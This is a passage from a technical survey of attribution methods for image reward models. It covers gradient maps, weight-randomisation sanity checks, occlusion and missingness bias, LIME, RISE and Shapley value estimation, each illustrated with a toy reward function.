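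A reward model has one score and no softmax over classes. Its predictions come from the Bradley–Terry rule, which uses the difference between the scores of two images. Adding a function g(I, p) to the reward changes that difference to

R(I₁, p) − R(I₂, p) + g(I₁, p) − g(I₂, p)

All preferences stay the same only if g(I₁, p) = g(I₂, p) for every pair of images. So g may vary with the prompt but not with the image, and its derivative with respect to the image is zero. Two reward models that agree on every preference probability therefore have identical raw gradient maps. Srinivas and Fleuret's argument does not apply to these maps, because a classifier compares several scores for one image, while a reward model compares two images under one prompt. The argument does still apply to attributions to the words of the prompt, since g can change freely from one prompt to another.

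Often only the ranking of images matters, for example when a developer keeps the highest-scoring of 64 images. Applying an increasing function h to the reward R doesn't change which image is chosen. The gradient of h(R) is h′(R)∇R, so every pixel's value is multiplied by the same positive number and the pattern of the raw gradient map stays the same. The pattern of an integrated gradients map can change, because h′(R) can vary during the fade from the baseline to the image and give some stages more weight.

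Two models are guaranteed to have the same raw gradients only if they agree exactly. In an appendix, Srinivas and Fleuret add a small, fast ripple, ε sin(mx), to a classifier's loss. It changes the loss by at most ε, but the derivatives by as much as mε. The same ripple in a reward model changes the difference in reward between two images by at most 2ε. The slope of σ is at most 1/4, so the preference probability changes by at most ε/2. With ε = 0.01 and m = 1,000, no probability changes by more than half a percentage point, yet a pixel's derivative can change by 10. Human comparisons are too few and too inconsistent to rule out such a ripple, so two reward models that fit the same data equally well can have very different gradients.

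The original argument does apply when a vision-language model gives its verdict in words, such as "yes" or "no". A softmax over possible words produces the answer, so a map of the "yes" logit alone has an arbitrary part. Explaining the "yes" logit minus the "no" logit removes that part, because g is added to both logits and cancels.

If logit gradients can take any form, it is puzzling that ordinary classifiers' gradients look meaningful. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the logits also unintentionally reflect how probable an image is among the training data. They trained versions of an 18-layer network on the small photographs of CIFAR-100, some with a penalty on large gradients and some with a term that improved this implicit model of the data. Gradients from both versions identified the ordinary network's unimportant pixels better than its own gradients did. Accuracy fell from 78.0% to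 76.6% with the penalty and to 72.2% with the other term. A similar penalty might also make a reward model's gradient maps more stable, but they tested only classifiers.

### Random weights

It can be harder to notice when a map never changes, because the map may look convincing. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) point out that an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a trained model, produces pictures much like some attribution maps. They therefore replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back toward the input, and recomputed the map at each stage. A map that depends on what the model has learned should change.

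Their largest test used Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and randomised it in 17 stages. They also tested small networks on MNIST and on a similar collection of clothing pictures. One measure of similarity was Spearman rank correlation, which compares the order in which two maps rank the pixels. Another was SSIM, which compares local patterns patch by patch. The results differed by method:

- Raw gradients and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed as the weights became random.
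- Guided backpropagation failed. It is a variant of the raw gradient that sets negative derivatives to zero at every ReLU unit, and its maps showed no change however much of the network was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies those maps by Grad-CAM's, failed too.
- Gradient times input and integrated gradients gave a mixed result. A bird's outline remained visible after several stages of randomisation, and the rank correlation stayed high when the calculation ignored signs. With signs included, it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

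The bird's outline remains visible because both methods multiply the gradient by the image. When the gradient turns into noise, the product is a noisy copy of the picture. Convolution can also produce outlines by itself. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single small filter, where the derivative at a pixel depends only on which nearby ReLU units are on. In a uniform area, the pattern of active units is the same around every pixel, so the derivative is constant and only the edges stand out.

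They also shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Raw gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM gave clearly different maps for these networks. Guided backpropagation still gave positive values to most of a digit, and integrated gradients still showed the digit's shape, though with different signs. The equivalent test for a reward model would be to shuffle which image won each comparison and retrain the model.

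### Objections to the test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that some methods failed sanity checks because of the task. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so a random network and a trained one may both respond to it, and a correct map would look similar for both. They designed tasks in which the right answer depends on only one part of the picture. In one, each picture combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the photograph from a chosen group of classes determined the label. The trained network's maps covered only the espresso, while a random network's maps covered both. Guided backpropagation and the raw gradient both passed on these tasks. The evidence is mainly example maps, but it shows that guided backpropagation can depend on learned weights. Generated images also often have one central subject, so a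 randomisation test on a reward model could mislead in the same way.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the scoring. SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

Here, σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, σ_AB is about zero, and so is the factor. A method that ignored the model and returned fresh noise each time would therefore get an excellent score. Raw gradients are noisy, which improves their scores on this test.

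Randomising from the top also leaves much of the model intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the output cannot respond to it under any random weights above them, so a correct map leaves the lake blank before and after randomisation. Features with strong values also tend to remain influential. Binder and colleagues derive a formula for a single unit with random weights that receives a strong and a weak group of inputs. If the groups contain the same number of inputs and the strong inputs are ten times larger, the weak group has only about a 3% chance of outweighing a positive contribution from the strong one. Skip connections preserve still more of the model's behaviour. In ResNet-34, the class scores before and after randomising a single layer remained strongly correlated, so the map should have stayed similar too.

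Binder and colleagues also compared the randomisation test with a form of occlusion, in which they replaced the 30 highest-ranked patches of each of 1,000 ImageNet images with blurred copies. Guided backpropagation found patches that mattered more to the classifier than those found by raw gradients, gradient times input or integrated gradients, although it does worse than all three on the randomisation test. Occlusion also has faults, as they acknowledge, but it does test the trained model. They recommend using randomisation only to check whether a map changes at all, and not to rank methods that pass.

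Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test with a smooth version that averages the maps of 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before the comparison, and randomises the network from the bottom up. Raw gradients and SmoothGrad did worse under it, which supports the complaint about noise. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on the classifier VGG-16, and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

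Their efficient version randomises the whole network at once and measures how much more complex the map becomes:

(ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e)

Here e is the map before randomisation, ê is the map afterwards, and ξ is the entropy of a histogram of the map's values, which is high when the values are spread evenly over many levels. A positive result means that the map has lost structure, as it should. This measure avoids SSIM, but the histogram doesn't record where the values are in the map. If randomisation moved the same values to entirely different places, the result would be zero, as if the map had not changed.

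Neither Yona and Greenfeld nor Binder and colleagues dispute that a method whose maps do not depend on the model cannot explain the model. The warning against judging maps by eye also stands. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it tested that leaves the backward pass unmodified was sensitive to random weights. The case against integrated gradients is weak, because the method passes when the comparison keeps the signs of the attributions. Guided backpropagation remains suspect on ordinary photographs, but the claim that it is independent of the model was too strong.

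*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes passing the checks as necessary but not sufficient. The raw gradient passes them, yet its map of the toy reward marks only region d, which contributes nothing to the score.

### Tests on vision transformers

Recent work has applied weight randomisation to vision transformers, which most current reward models use to encode images. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) randomised the attention layers of the classifier DeiT-small from the top down, and its attention-based maps became fragmented. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) also found large changes in the maps of its own transformer. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, compared 11 classifiers, including two vision transformers.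 Pretraining generally made the maps depend more on learned weights, but it did not consistently make them match the marked object or diseased area better. The first result is encouraging for reward models, since most start from a pretrained network.

The outcome of a randomisation test can depend on how similarity is measured. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) randomised all the weights of a vision transformer for medical images and compared maps by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two maps are proportional. Integrated gradients fell to 0.628. The map that the model produces as part of its own prediction seemed to fail the test because it stayed at 0.963, but its ranking of patches was negatively correlated with the original ranking, and only 10.9% of the top tenth of patches were the same, against 10% expected by chance. Cosine similarity is close to 1 for two nearly uniform maps without negative values,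 even if their peaks are in different places. For example, the maps (1.2, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 1.2) have a cosine similarity of 0.99 but different top patches. A gradient-weighted attention method also stayed close to 1 on this measure, although its ranking and top patches changed.

Other measures give equally conflicting results. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) tested the SplitLRP method after randomising the last three layers of VGG-16, a convolutional classifier. The rank correlation was about 1.00, suggesting no change, while SSIM was between 0.45 and 0.56. *Playing the network backward* (2026) omits SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' objections, and reports rank correlation and a comparison of edge directions after randomising every layer.

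All of these tests used image classifiers, and there seems to be no published equivalent for a vision-language reward model. Randomising only the score head would be a weak test, because the layers that process the image would remain intact. A useful test would randomise the whole model, keep the signs of the map, and check whether the top patches before and after randomisation overlap more than expected by chance.

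## What does hiding part of an image reveal, and what should replace it?

Perturbation methods require access only to a model's scores, not its weights. But the hidden region must be filled with other pixel values, and the choice of reference input that supplies them can completely change the attribution map.

### Occlusion step by step

The simplest perturbation method comes from Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. They wanted to know whether a classifier had located the object in a photograph or was relying on its surroundings, so they moved a grey square over the picture and recorded the classifier's output at each position. For a reward model, the steps are:

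1. Score the original image, which gives R(I, p).
2. Choose a patch size and a stride, which is the distance the patch moves between positions.
3. Fill the patch at its first position with the reference input, such as grey, and leave all other pixels alone.
4. Score the altered image Iⱼ and record the drop, Δⱼ = R(I, p) − R(Iⱼ, p).
5. Move the patch by one stride and repeat until it has covered the whole image.

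A patch 32 pixels square, moved across a 224 by 224 pixel image with a stride of 16, has (224 − 32)/16 + 1 = 13 positions across and 13 down. The model therefore scores 169 altered images, plus the original. A stride of 32 requires only 49 altered images because the patches don't overlap, while a stride of 1 requires 37,249. At a stride of 16, most pixels lie under four patches, and the map can give each pixel the average of the four drops in score. A corner pixel lies under only one patch, so its value comes from a single measurement.

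The drop is positive when hiding the patch lowers the score and negative when hiding it raises the score. A developer would hope to see a negative drop for a deformed hand. Occlusion keeps regions that lower the score, whereas Grad-CAM's final ReLU discards them. Subtracting one score from the other also cancels their arbitrary constant.

### How patch size changes the map

Selvaraju and colleagues made occlusion maps for a classifier's "tiger cat" score with six patch sizes, from 10 to 90 pixels wide. They judged by eye that 35 pixels was a good compromise between a sharp map and a smooth one. In a 224-by-224-pixel image, the smallest patch covers 0.2% of the area and the largest covers 16%. In a picture of a hand holding a cup, the smallest patch may hide one knuckle and leave the rest of the hand visible, so the score hardly changes. The largest may hide the hand, sleeve and cup together,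 and then a drop in the score doesn't show which of them mattered.

A larger patch can also reveal evidence that smaller patches miss. In the toy reward, b and c are duplicate evidence, so blackening either one alone doesn't lower the reward, but a patch that covers both lowers it by 1.

### The toy reward under three fillings

The toy reward R = min(1, 2a) + min(1, b + c) + 0.1 sin(10πd) equals 2 for the fully bright image (1, 1, 1, 1). The table shows the drop in R from filling each region alone and from filling all four at once.

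| Filling | a | b | c | d | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Dark grey (0.25) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Mid-grey (0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When each region is hidden with black, the map highlights a but misses b and c. The four separate drops add up to 1, but blackening the whole image lowers the score by 2, so occlusion does not satisfy completeness. Dark grey halves the value for a. It also makes d appear to lower the score, because the grey's brightness, 0.25, happens to fall on a crest of the ripple.

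Filling any region with mid-grey doesn't lower the score, even when the grey replaces the entire image. At a brightness of 0.5, region a's term is still 1, b and c still add up to 1, and the ripple is zero. The map correctly shows that the score doesn't depend on whether the regions are bright or mid-grey, but it doesn't show whether the score depends on their being bright rather than black. An occlusion result is always a comparison with one particular reference input, so a map is incomplete if its caption doesn't name the filling.

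### Soft blurs and random masks

A square patch has hard edges that were not in the picture. In 2018, Greydanus and colleagues, who studied agents that play Atari games, avoided them by blurring a soft-edged spot instead:

I′ = (1 − M) ⊙ I + M ⊙ blur(I)

Here ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and M is a smooth bump that equals 1 at the centre of the spot and fades to 0 around it, so the blur is full at the centre and gradually fades out. Moving the spot over the image produces a map, just as moving a square does.

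Neither version finds duplicate evidence that lies further apart than the width of the patch. RISE, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced in 2018, gets round this by hiding many scattered regions at once, at random, and repeating this with many different masks. Write Mₖᵢ = 1 if mask k leaves pixel i visible and 0 if it hides the pixel, and q for the chance that a pixel stays visible. With N masks and black as the filling,

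φᵢ = (1/(Nq)) Σₖ R(I ⊙ Mₖ, p) · Mₖᵢ

This is roughly the average score of the copies in which pixel i is visible. The formula suits a classifier's probability better than a reward, because adding a constant to every score changes some pixels' values more than others. With 100 masks and q = 0.5, a given pixel is visible in 50 copies on average, but this count typically varies by about 5, or 10%. For a reward model with scores near 25, such as HPSv2, this chance variation shifts a pixel's value by about 2.5, half the gap between the best and worst generators in HPSv2's published averages for animation prompts. Subtracting the average score of the copies that hide the pixel from the average score of those that show it removes the problem.

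On the toy reward, with black filling and q = 0.5, this difference is (1, 0.5, 0.5, 0). The shared term is 1 when b is visible and averages 0.5 when b is hidden, because c is still visible half the time. Random masking therefore detects the duplicates, though their values depend on how much of the image each mask hides. If regions stay visible 90% of the time, b and c get only 0.1 each, because a mask rarely hides both.

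### LIME's linear model

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, starts from the same kind of randomly hidden copies but fits a linear model to their scores. As Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) explain in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, the fitted model stands in for the real one near the image in question, and its weights serve as the explanation. With zₖᵢ = 1 if copy k shows region i and 0 otherwise, a common version chooses the weights that minimise

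Σₖ (R(Iₖ, p) − w₀ − Σᵢ wᵢ zₖᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ wᵢ²

The weight wᵢ estimates how much showing region i adds to the score. The last term keeps the weights from growing too large when there are few copies. Adding a constant to every score changes only w₀, so the map stays the same. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) used 1,000 copies per image, which takes about six times as many scorings as the occlusion example above.

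The fit to the toy reward also gives weights of (1, 0.5, 0.5, 0), with w₀ = 0.25, when there are many copies, half of the regions are hidden at random and λ is very small. The linear model predicts a score of 2.25 for the original image instead of 2, because a sum of separate weights cannot represent the fact that b and c duplicate each other. Samek and colleagues describe Shapley values as a related kind of occlusion that uses a much broader set of hiding patterns.

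Using more partly hidden copies does not make up for an uninformative filling. When the filling is mid-grey, every partly hidden copy of the toy image scores 2, so random masking and LIME both assign zero to all four regions.

### Masks found by optimisation

Fong and Vedaldi proposed in 2017 to search for the mask that does the most damage instead of trying masks at random. The mask m gives each region a value from 0 (hidden) to 1 (visible), and mixes the image with the reference input accordingly: I_m = m ⊙ I + (1 − m) ⊙ I₀. For a reward model, the search minimises

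R(I_m, p) + λ₁ Σᵢ (1 − mᵢ) + λ₂ · roughness(m)

The λ₁ term penalises every region hidden, and the λ₂ term penalises sharp changes between neighbouring regions. The result is a small, compact area whose removal lowers the score most. Minimising −R instead would search for the area whose removal raises the score most. Optimisers use the gradient of the score with respect to the mask, so this method, unlike the others here, normally requires the model's weights. The right λ₁ also depends on the scale of the score, which differs between reward models.

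On the toy reward with a black reference input and no roughness penalty, the search blackens a whenever λ₁ is below 1. It blackens both b and c whenever λ₁ is below 0.5, because removing their shared term incurs the penalty for two regions. The search can therefore find duplicates without random sampling. But it also darkens d to a brightness of about 0.95, where the ripple is at its lowest point and the score drops by 0.1. Blackening d completely would leave the score unchanged, so the search has found a pattern that lowers the score rather than a region whose absence lowers it. Such patterns can lower the score far more in a deep network, and smooth masks and added noise are meant to discourage them.

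### Hiding whole objects

Square patches cut across objects, which makes the map harder to read. Li, Sycara and Iyer (2018), in *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning*, hid whole objects in Atari frames instead. They located each object by matching the frame against stored pictures, painted over it in the background colour, and recorded the change in the agent's Q-value, its estimate of the future reward from an action. They called an object "good" if hiding it lowered the Q-value and "bad" if hiding it raised the Q-value. The calculation is the same for a reward model, with R in place of the Q-value. They counted two passes through the network per object, but the original frame only needs scoring once, so k objects can take as few as k + 1 passes.

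Painting over an object works well in a game with a plain background. A generated photograph of a beach has no single background colour, and painting a dog flat grey leaves an outline that still shows a dog was there. Covering the dog with a rectangle hides the outline, but it also hides some of the sand around the dog.

### A grey square is part of the picture

A photograph with a grey square in it is out-of-distribution, meaning it differs from the model's training images. The drop in score therefore reflects both the loss of what the square covers and the model's response to the square itself. Jain and colleagues call this distortion missingness bias.

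This distortion should be worse for a model of image quality than for a classifier. A grey square in a corner doesn't change which animal is in a photograph, so a good classifier should ignore it. But when a reward model's score drops by 1, it predicts that 73% of people would prefer the original to the copy with the square. Many of them would prefer it just because it has no square, so a good reward model should lower its score for any grey square.

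Suppose a grey square lowers the score by 0.5 wherever it is placed, and a deformed hand lowers it by 0.3. Covering the hand removes the flaw but adds the square, so the score falls by 0.2. The map therefore marks the hand as a region that raises the score. Subtracting the average drop over all patches would correct the sign in this example if the other patches had little effect of their own. But the square's effect probably varies with its position, since grey blends into an overcast sky and stands out on a face.

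### Missingness bias in classifiers

Jain and colleagues measured the bias on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They compared ResNet-50, a convolutional classifier with 26 million parameters, with ViT-S, a vision transformer with 22 million. For ResNet-50, they blacked out patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Depending on which patches were black, the model's prediction for one photograph of a flatworm changed to cliff dwelling, jigsaw puzzle or crossword puzzle, which a grid of black squares resembles a little.

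The same thing happened across the dataset. With half of the patches black, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated categories, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Its predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were blacked out first, and once a quarter of the image was black, the new predictions were mostly unrelated to the image. Filling the patches with the dataset's average colour, random colours or random pixels gave similar results. So did using patches from 14 to 56 pixels wide, although very large patches caused less bias.

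They then tested how this affects LIME. They made LIME maps using eight fill colours, each with red, green and blue either fully on or fully off, and compared the top-ranked patches for all 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, the maps agreed with each other barely more than random maps would. In a deletion test, which hides the highest-ranked patches and checks whether the model's answer changes, ResNet-50's LIME maps did about as well as random ones. The deletion test has the same bias, so we can't tell from this result whether the maps or the test was wrong.

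### Leaving patches out of a vision transformer

A vision transformer can process an image with patches removed and nothing put in their place, because its attention layers accept any number of tokens. Jain and colleagues deleted the tokens of the hidden patches and gave the model the rest, with their original positions. ViT-S's predictions mostly stayed the same even when large parts of the image were missing, and when they changed, the new label was usually related, such as "sea slug" instead of "flatworm".

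Dropping tokens makes the choice of colour irrelevant, so the eight LIME maps are identical by construction and their agreement is not evidence of accuracy. The deletion test provides better evidence. Deletion guided by ViT-S's own LIME maps changed its answers faster than deletion guided by maps from a second ViT-S, maps from ResNet-50 or random maps. Blacking out patches biased ViT-S less than it biased ResNet-50, but more than dropping tokens did. Retraining ResNet-50 with half of the patches blacked out also reduced its bias, but the maps then explain the retrained model rather than the original.

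If the image encoder of PickScore or HPSv2 is a vision transformer, a developer with access to its code could drop tokens in the same way. This isn't possible with the convolutional game rewards. Jain and colleagues tested only classifiers, and their results may not carry over fully to reward models. A classifier can recognise a flatworm from half of the image's patches, but half a picture has no obviously correct score for composition or coherence.

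Black patches can mislead transformers too. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, fine-tuned a vision transformer to find tumours in brain scans. Blacking out irrelevant parts of a scan changed the model's answer from "tumor" to "healthy" while the tumour was still visible. Predictions shifted towards "healthy" across the dataset, even when the central patches, where a tumour was most likely, stayed visible.

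They leave the model unchanged and fit a linear transformation, Wz + b, to the class scores z of the partly hidden images, so that the corrected prediction matches the model's prediction for the complete image. This often worked better than retraining the model or changing the transformer to ignore hidden patches. A reward model outputs a single score R, so the transformation would reduce to wR + b. If w is positive and the same amount is hidden each time, this can change the size and sign of the score drops but not their order. It could correct for a grey square that lowers the score equally everywhere, but not for one whose effect depends on its position.

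### Blur and inpainting

The other approach is to fill the hidden region with something less conspicuous. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) mentions an early example from 2014, in which Zhou and colleagues replaced the grey square with random pixel values. Noise is as unusual in a photograph as flat grey, whereas blur and inpainting stay closer to a normal picture.

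Blurring a region removes its detail but keeps its average colour. Jain and colleagues found that blurring caused less bias in ResNet-50 than filling with a fixed colour did. However, they could still roughly tell what was in a photograph after blurring all of it, so a small drop in score may only mean that the blurred version kept enough information. If a reward model gives higher scores to images with a warm orange sky, the attribution map misses this dependence because blurring hardly changes the sky's colour. Annotators may also mark an image down for a smeared face, and a reward model trained on their choices can do the same, so the drop in score after blurring a face may measure a learned penalty for blur.

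Generative inpainting has another model paint new content that fits the surroundings. Samek and colleagues mention it as an improvement on grey, because grey patches can introduce visual artefacts. Sridhar and colleagues caution that such complex fillings can introduce artefacts of their own. For a reward model there is a more basic difficulty, which is that inpainting may repair the very flaw under study. If a developer masks a six-fingered hand, the inpainting model will probably paint a hand there, perhaps with five fingers. The drop is then

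R(image with the six-fingered hand, p) − R(image with the new hand, p)

A negative value suggests that the reward model penalises the flaw, but it doesn't measure what the hand contributes, because both pictures contain a hand. If the new hand is just as deformed, the drop may be near zero even though the model penalises deformed hands heavily. Masking half of a dog has a similar result, since the inpainting model can complete the dog from the visible half.

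The result also varies from one inpainting to the next, so each region needs several copies. Averaging over them estimates how the original content compares with what the inpainting model would typically put there. It doesn't measure what the region adds compared with nothing, so the developer should label each map with the comparison it shows. To measure the effect of the hand's presence, the developer has to steer the inpainting towards an empty sleeve or plain background and check that the new picture has no other faults.

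### Recent uses on vision-language and robot models

Despite these problems, researchers still use plain black squares on current models. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Multimodal Chemistry Olympiad Exams* (Cui, Yao and colleagues, 2025) moved a 56-pixel-wide black square over exam figures in steps of 28 pixels and recorded the drop in the log-probability of the model's chosen answer. When the model was asked to reason step by step, more regions of the figure influenced its answer, while direct answers often depended on a few. Images in the paper's local exams average 1234 by 630 pixels, a size that requires about 900 positions of the square. Many of the figures are diagrams and charts, where a black square on a white background is a conspicuous new object.

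When there are many regions, random masking needs fewer model runs than hiding each region in turn. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, studied a model that turns three camera views and an instruction into robot movements. Each view has 16 by 16 tokens, so hiding them one by one would take 768 runs for every moment analysed. They instead used 100 random masks, filled the hidden areas with blur, and recorded the squared change in the predicted movement. This took 5.18 seconds, compared with 0.079 seconds for a single model run. They then measured the share of the highest-ranked tokens that fell on irrelevant things such as walls, reflections and distracting objects. Tasks with a larger share had lower success rates, with a correlation of −0.77 at the best of five cut-offs. However, some tasks were familiar and others unfamiliar, and unfamiliarity could explain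 both the larger shares and the failures.

In *Same Answer, Different Evidence*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) made occlusion part of the training signal for small vision-language models. They blacked out the 60% of the image that a response attended to most, measured how much less likely the response became, and gave larger drops a higher reward. Blacking out attended regions gave an average benchmark score of 65.9 on Qwen3.5-0.8B and 62.6 on InternVL3-1B, compared with 65.1 and 61.1 for random regions of the same total size. They also tried blacking out the whole image and adding Gaussian noise, and noise did worst on both models. These scores measure how much each method helped training, not how accurate an attribution map made with it would be.

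## How do Shapley values share a score among image regions?

Single occlusion misses duplicate regions, and random masks give those regions values that depend on how much of the image each mask hides. Shapley values remove that dependence by averaging each region's effect on the score over every order in which the regions could be added. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 for cooperative games, in which players earn a payoff together and must divide it.

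### Regions as players

For a reward model, the players are the n regions of the image. Let S be a set of regions, and let I_S be the image in which only those regions are visible and the reference input fills the rest. The payoff of S is the score of this partly hidden image:

v(S) = R(I_S, p)

Now reveal the regions one by one, starting from the reference input. When region i appears, the score changes by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), where S contains the regions already visible. This change is the region's marginal contribution, and the Shapley value φᵢ is its average over all n! orders. Many orders have the same regions before i, and grouping them gives

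φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of regions that leaves out i. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the regions in which exactly the regions in S come before i. Single occlusion uses only one term of this sum, because it measures what a region adds when it is added last.

### What the axioms require

The Shapley value is the only way of dividing a payoff that satisfies four axioms, which Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, set out for machine-learning models. For a reward model they amount to the following:

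- Completeness, which game theorists call efficiency. The values must add up to the full difference in score.
- Symmetry. Two regions that always make the same difference to the score get the same value, so two equally convincing dogs get equal shares even if one stands in the centre.
- Dummy. A region that never changes the score gets zero.
- Linearity. If a reward is a weighted sum of separate scores, its map is the same weighted sum of their maps. A developer could compute one map for aesthetics and one for match with the prompt, then add them. Later work has proved limits on every method that has both this property and completeness.

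*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) made Shapley values a standard tool for explaining models under the name SHAP. Lundberg and Lee used a different set of axioms and argued that symmetry was redundant. Sundararajan and Najmi give a counterexample using the product of three features that all equal 1. Revealing the features in one fixed order meets Lundberg and Lee's conditions but gives all the credit to the last feature.

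### The toy reward under four methods

The toy image has four fully bright regions, and its reward is min(1, 2a) + min(1, b + c) + 0.1 sin(10πd). With black as the reference input, region a adds 1 whenever it appears, and d adds 0 because its ripple is zero at both black and full brightness. The contributions of b and c depend on their order:

- If b appears before c, b raises their shared term from 0 to 1 and c adds nothing.
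- If c appears before b, c adds 1 and b adds nothing.

Each case covers half of the 24 orders, so b and c both average 0.5. The Shapley values are (1, 0.5, 0.5, 0), which add up to 2, the full difference in score between the image and an all-black one.

| Method | a | b | c | d | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 | π | π |
| Single occlusion, black | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients from black | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
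| Shapley values, black | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |

Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree here because both are linear and complete. Linearity lets us attribute each of the reward's three terms separately. If a term contains only one region, that region gets all the credit for it. Regions b and c share a term, but they are interchangeable and equally bright, so any symmetric method splits that term equally between them.

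Shapley values and integrated gradients no longer agree if c is only half as bright as b. With b = 1 and c = 0.5, the shared term is still 1. Region b adds 1 if it appears first and 0.5 if it appears second, so its Shapley value is 0.75 and c gets 0.25. Integrated gradients fades both regions in together, and the term reaches its maximum two-thirds of the way through. This gives b 0.67 and c 0.33, in proportion to their brightness.

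Sundararajan and Najmi show the same difference with the cube of x₁ + x₂, where x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 1. Integrated gradients gives 180 and 36, a ratio of 5 to 1, while the Shapley values are 170 and 46. They also use the minimum of 5 and 1, which resembles a reward that depends on the worst part of an image. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the smaller number. They mistakenly print the Shapley values as 2.5 and −1.5, but their own formula gives 0.5 each.

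### Integrated gradients as the continuous case

Integrated gradients is also a Shapley value, but its players are small steps in each feature's value. Sundararajan and Najmi divide each feature's change from the reference input to the image into many such steps. When the steps are added in random order, all the features change at roughly the same pace. As the steps shrink, these random paths converge to a straight line between the two inputs. For a smooth function, each feature's total Shapley value then converges to its integrated gradients score.

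Three steps are enough to show this in the example with b = 1 and c = 0.5. We split b into two steps of 0.5 and keep c as one step. Any two of the three steps bring the term to its maximum, so by symmetry each step gets a third. Region b therefore gets 0.67 and c gets 0.33, the same as with integrated gradients.

The two methods also compute attributions from different altered images. Integrated gradients uses dimmed versions of the whole picture, whereas Shapley values use images that mix original and black regions, which Sundararajan and Najmi consider less realistic.

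### Estimating the values

Exact Shapley values require a score for every set of regions. One map with 16 regions requires 2¹⁶ = 65,536 scores, and one with a 7 by 7 grid requires about 563 trillion. In practice, people estimate the values from a sample of these sets.

Permutation sampling draws random orders of the regions and averages each region's marginal contributions across them. *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (2021) traces the method to a 1960 study of voting in the US electoral college. Adding n regions one at a time, from the reference input to the full image, takes n + 1 scorings and gives one marginal contribution for every region. With 16 regions, 100 orders take at most 1,700 scorings.

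The estimate is correct on average, and its typical error after m orders is

s / √m

where s is the standard deviation of the region's marginal contribution. For region b of the toy reward, the contribution is 0 or 1 with equal chance, so s = 0.5. The error is about 0.05 after 100 orders, and halving it takes 400. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) describes guarantees for a finite number of samples that use Hoeffding's inequality. For b, 185 orders are enough to keep the error below 0.1 with 95% confidence. These guarantees require a known range or variance for the marginal contributions, and a reward score usually has no fixed range, so a developer would have to estimate the variance from the sample.

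KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, gets the values from a linear regression instead. Like LIME, it scores randomly masked copies and fits one weight per region, but it gives each copy an importance that depends on how many regions are visible. It minimises

Σ_S w(S) · (v(S) − φ₀ − Σ_{i∈S} φᵢ)², with w(S) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|) ]

C(n, |S|) is the number of sets of size |S|. For 16 regions, w is 0.0625 when one region is visible and about 0.00002 when eight are. Copies that show or hide a single region get the largest weights because they isolate that region's effect. The formula divides by zero for the empty set and the full set, so KernelSHAP treats their weights as infinite. This forces the fit to match the scores of the reference input and the original image exactly, which guarantees completeness.

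KernelSHAP's regression gives the exact Shapley values when it includes every set of regions. LIME's weights match them for the toy reward, but not in general. If three regions duplicated each other instead of two, KernelSHAP would give each a third of the shared term, while LIME with half of the regions hidden would give each a quarter, leaving a quarter of the term unexplained.

Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, ran KernelSHAP 250 times on one prediction by a census-income model and found that almost all the error was random variation rather than bias. They recommend scoring each random mask together with its opposite, which shows the regions the mask hides. This reduced the variation for the same number of scorings. They also estimate the remaining uncertainty, so a program can stop sampling once that uncertainty is small enough. Pairing also works well with orders. In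 the toy reward, any order and its reverse together give b exactly 0.5.

### Class activation maps as approximate Shapley values

Grad-CAM belongs to a family called class activation maps. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, derives several of them as cheap approximations to Shapley values. The players are the positions in a layer's feature maps, and a missing position has all its features set to zero. If the score were linear in the features, each position would add the same amount in every order:

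φⱼ ≈ Σₖ (∂R/∂Aᵏⱼ) · Aᵏⱼ

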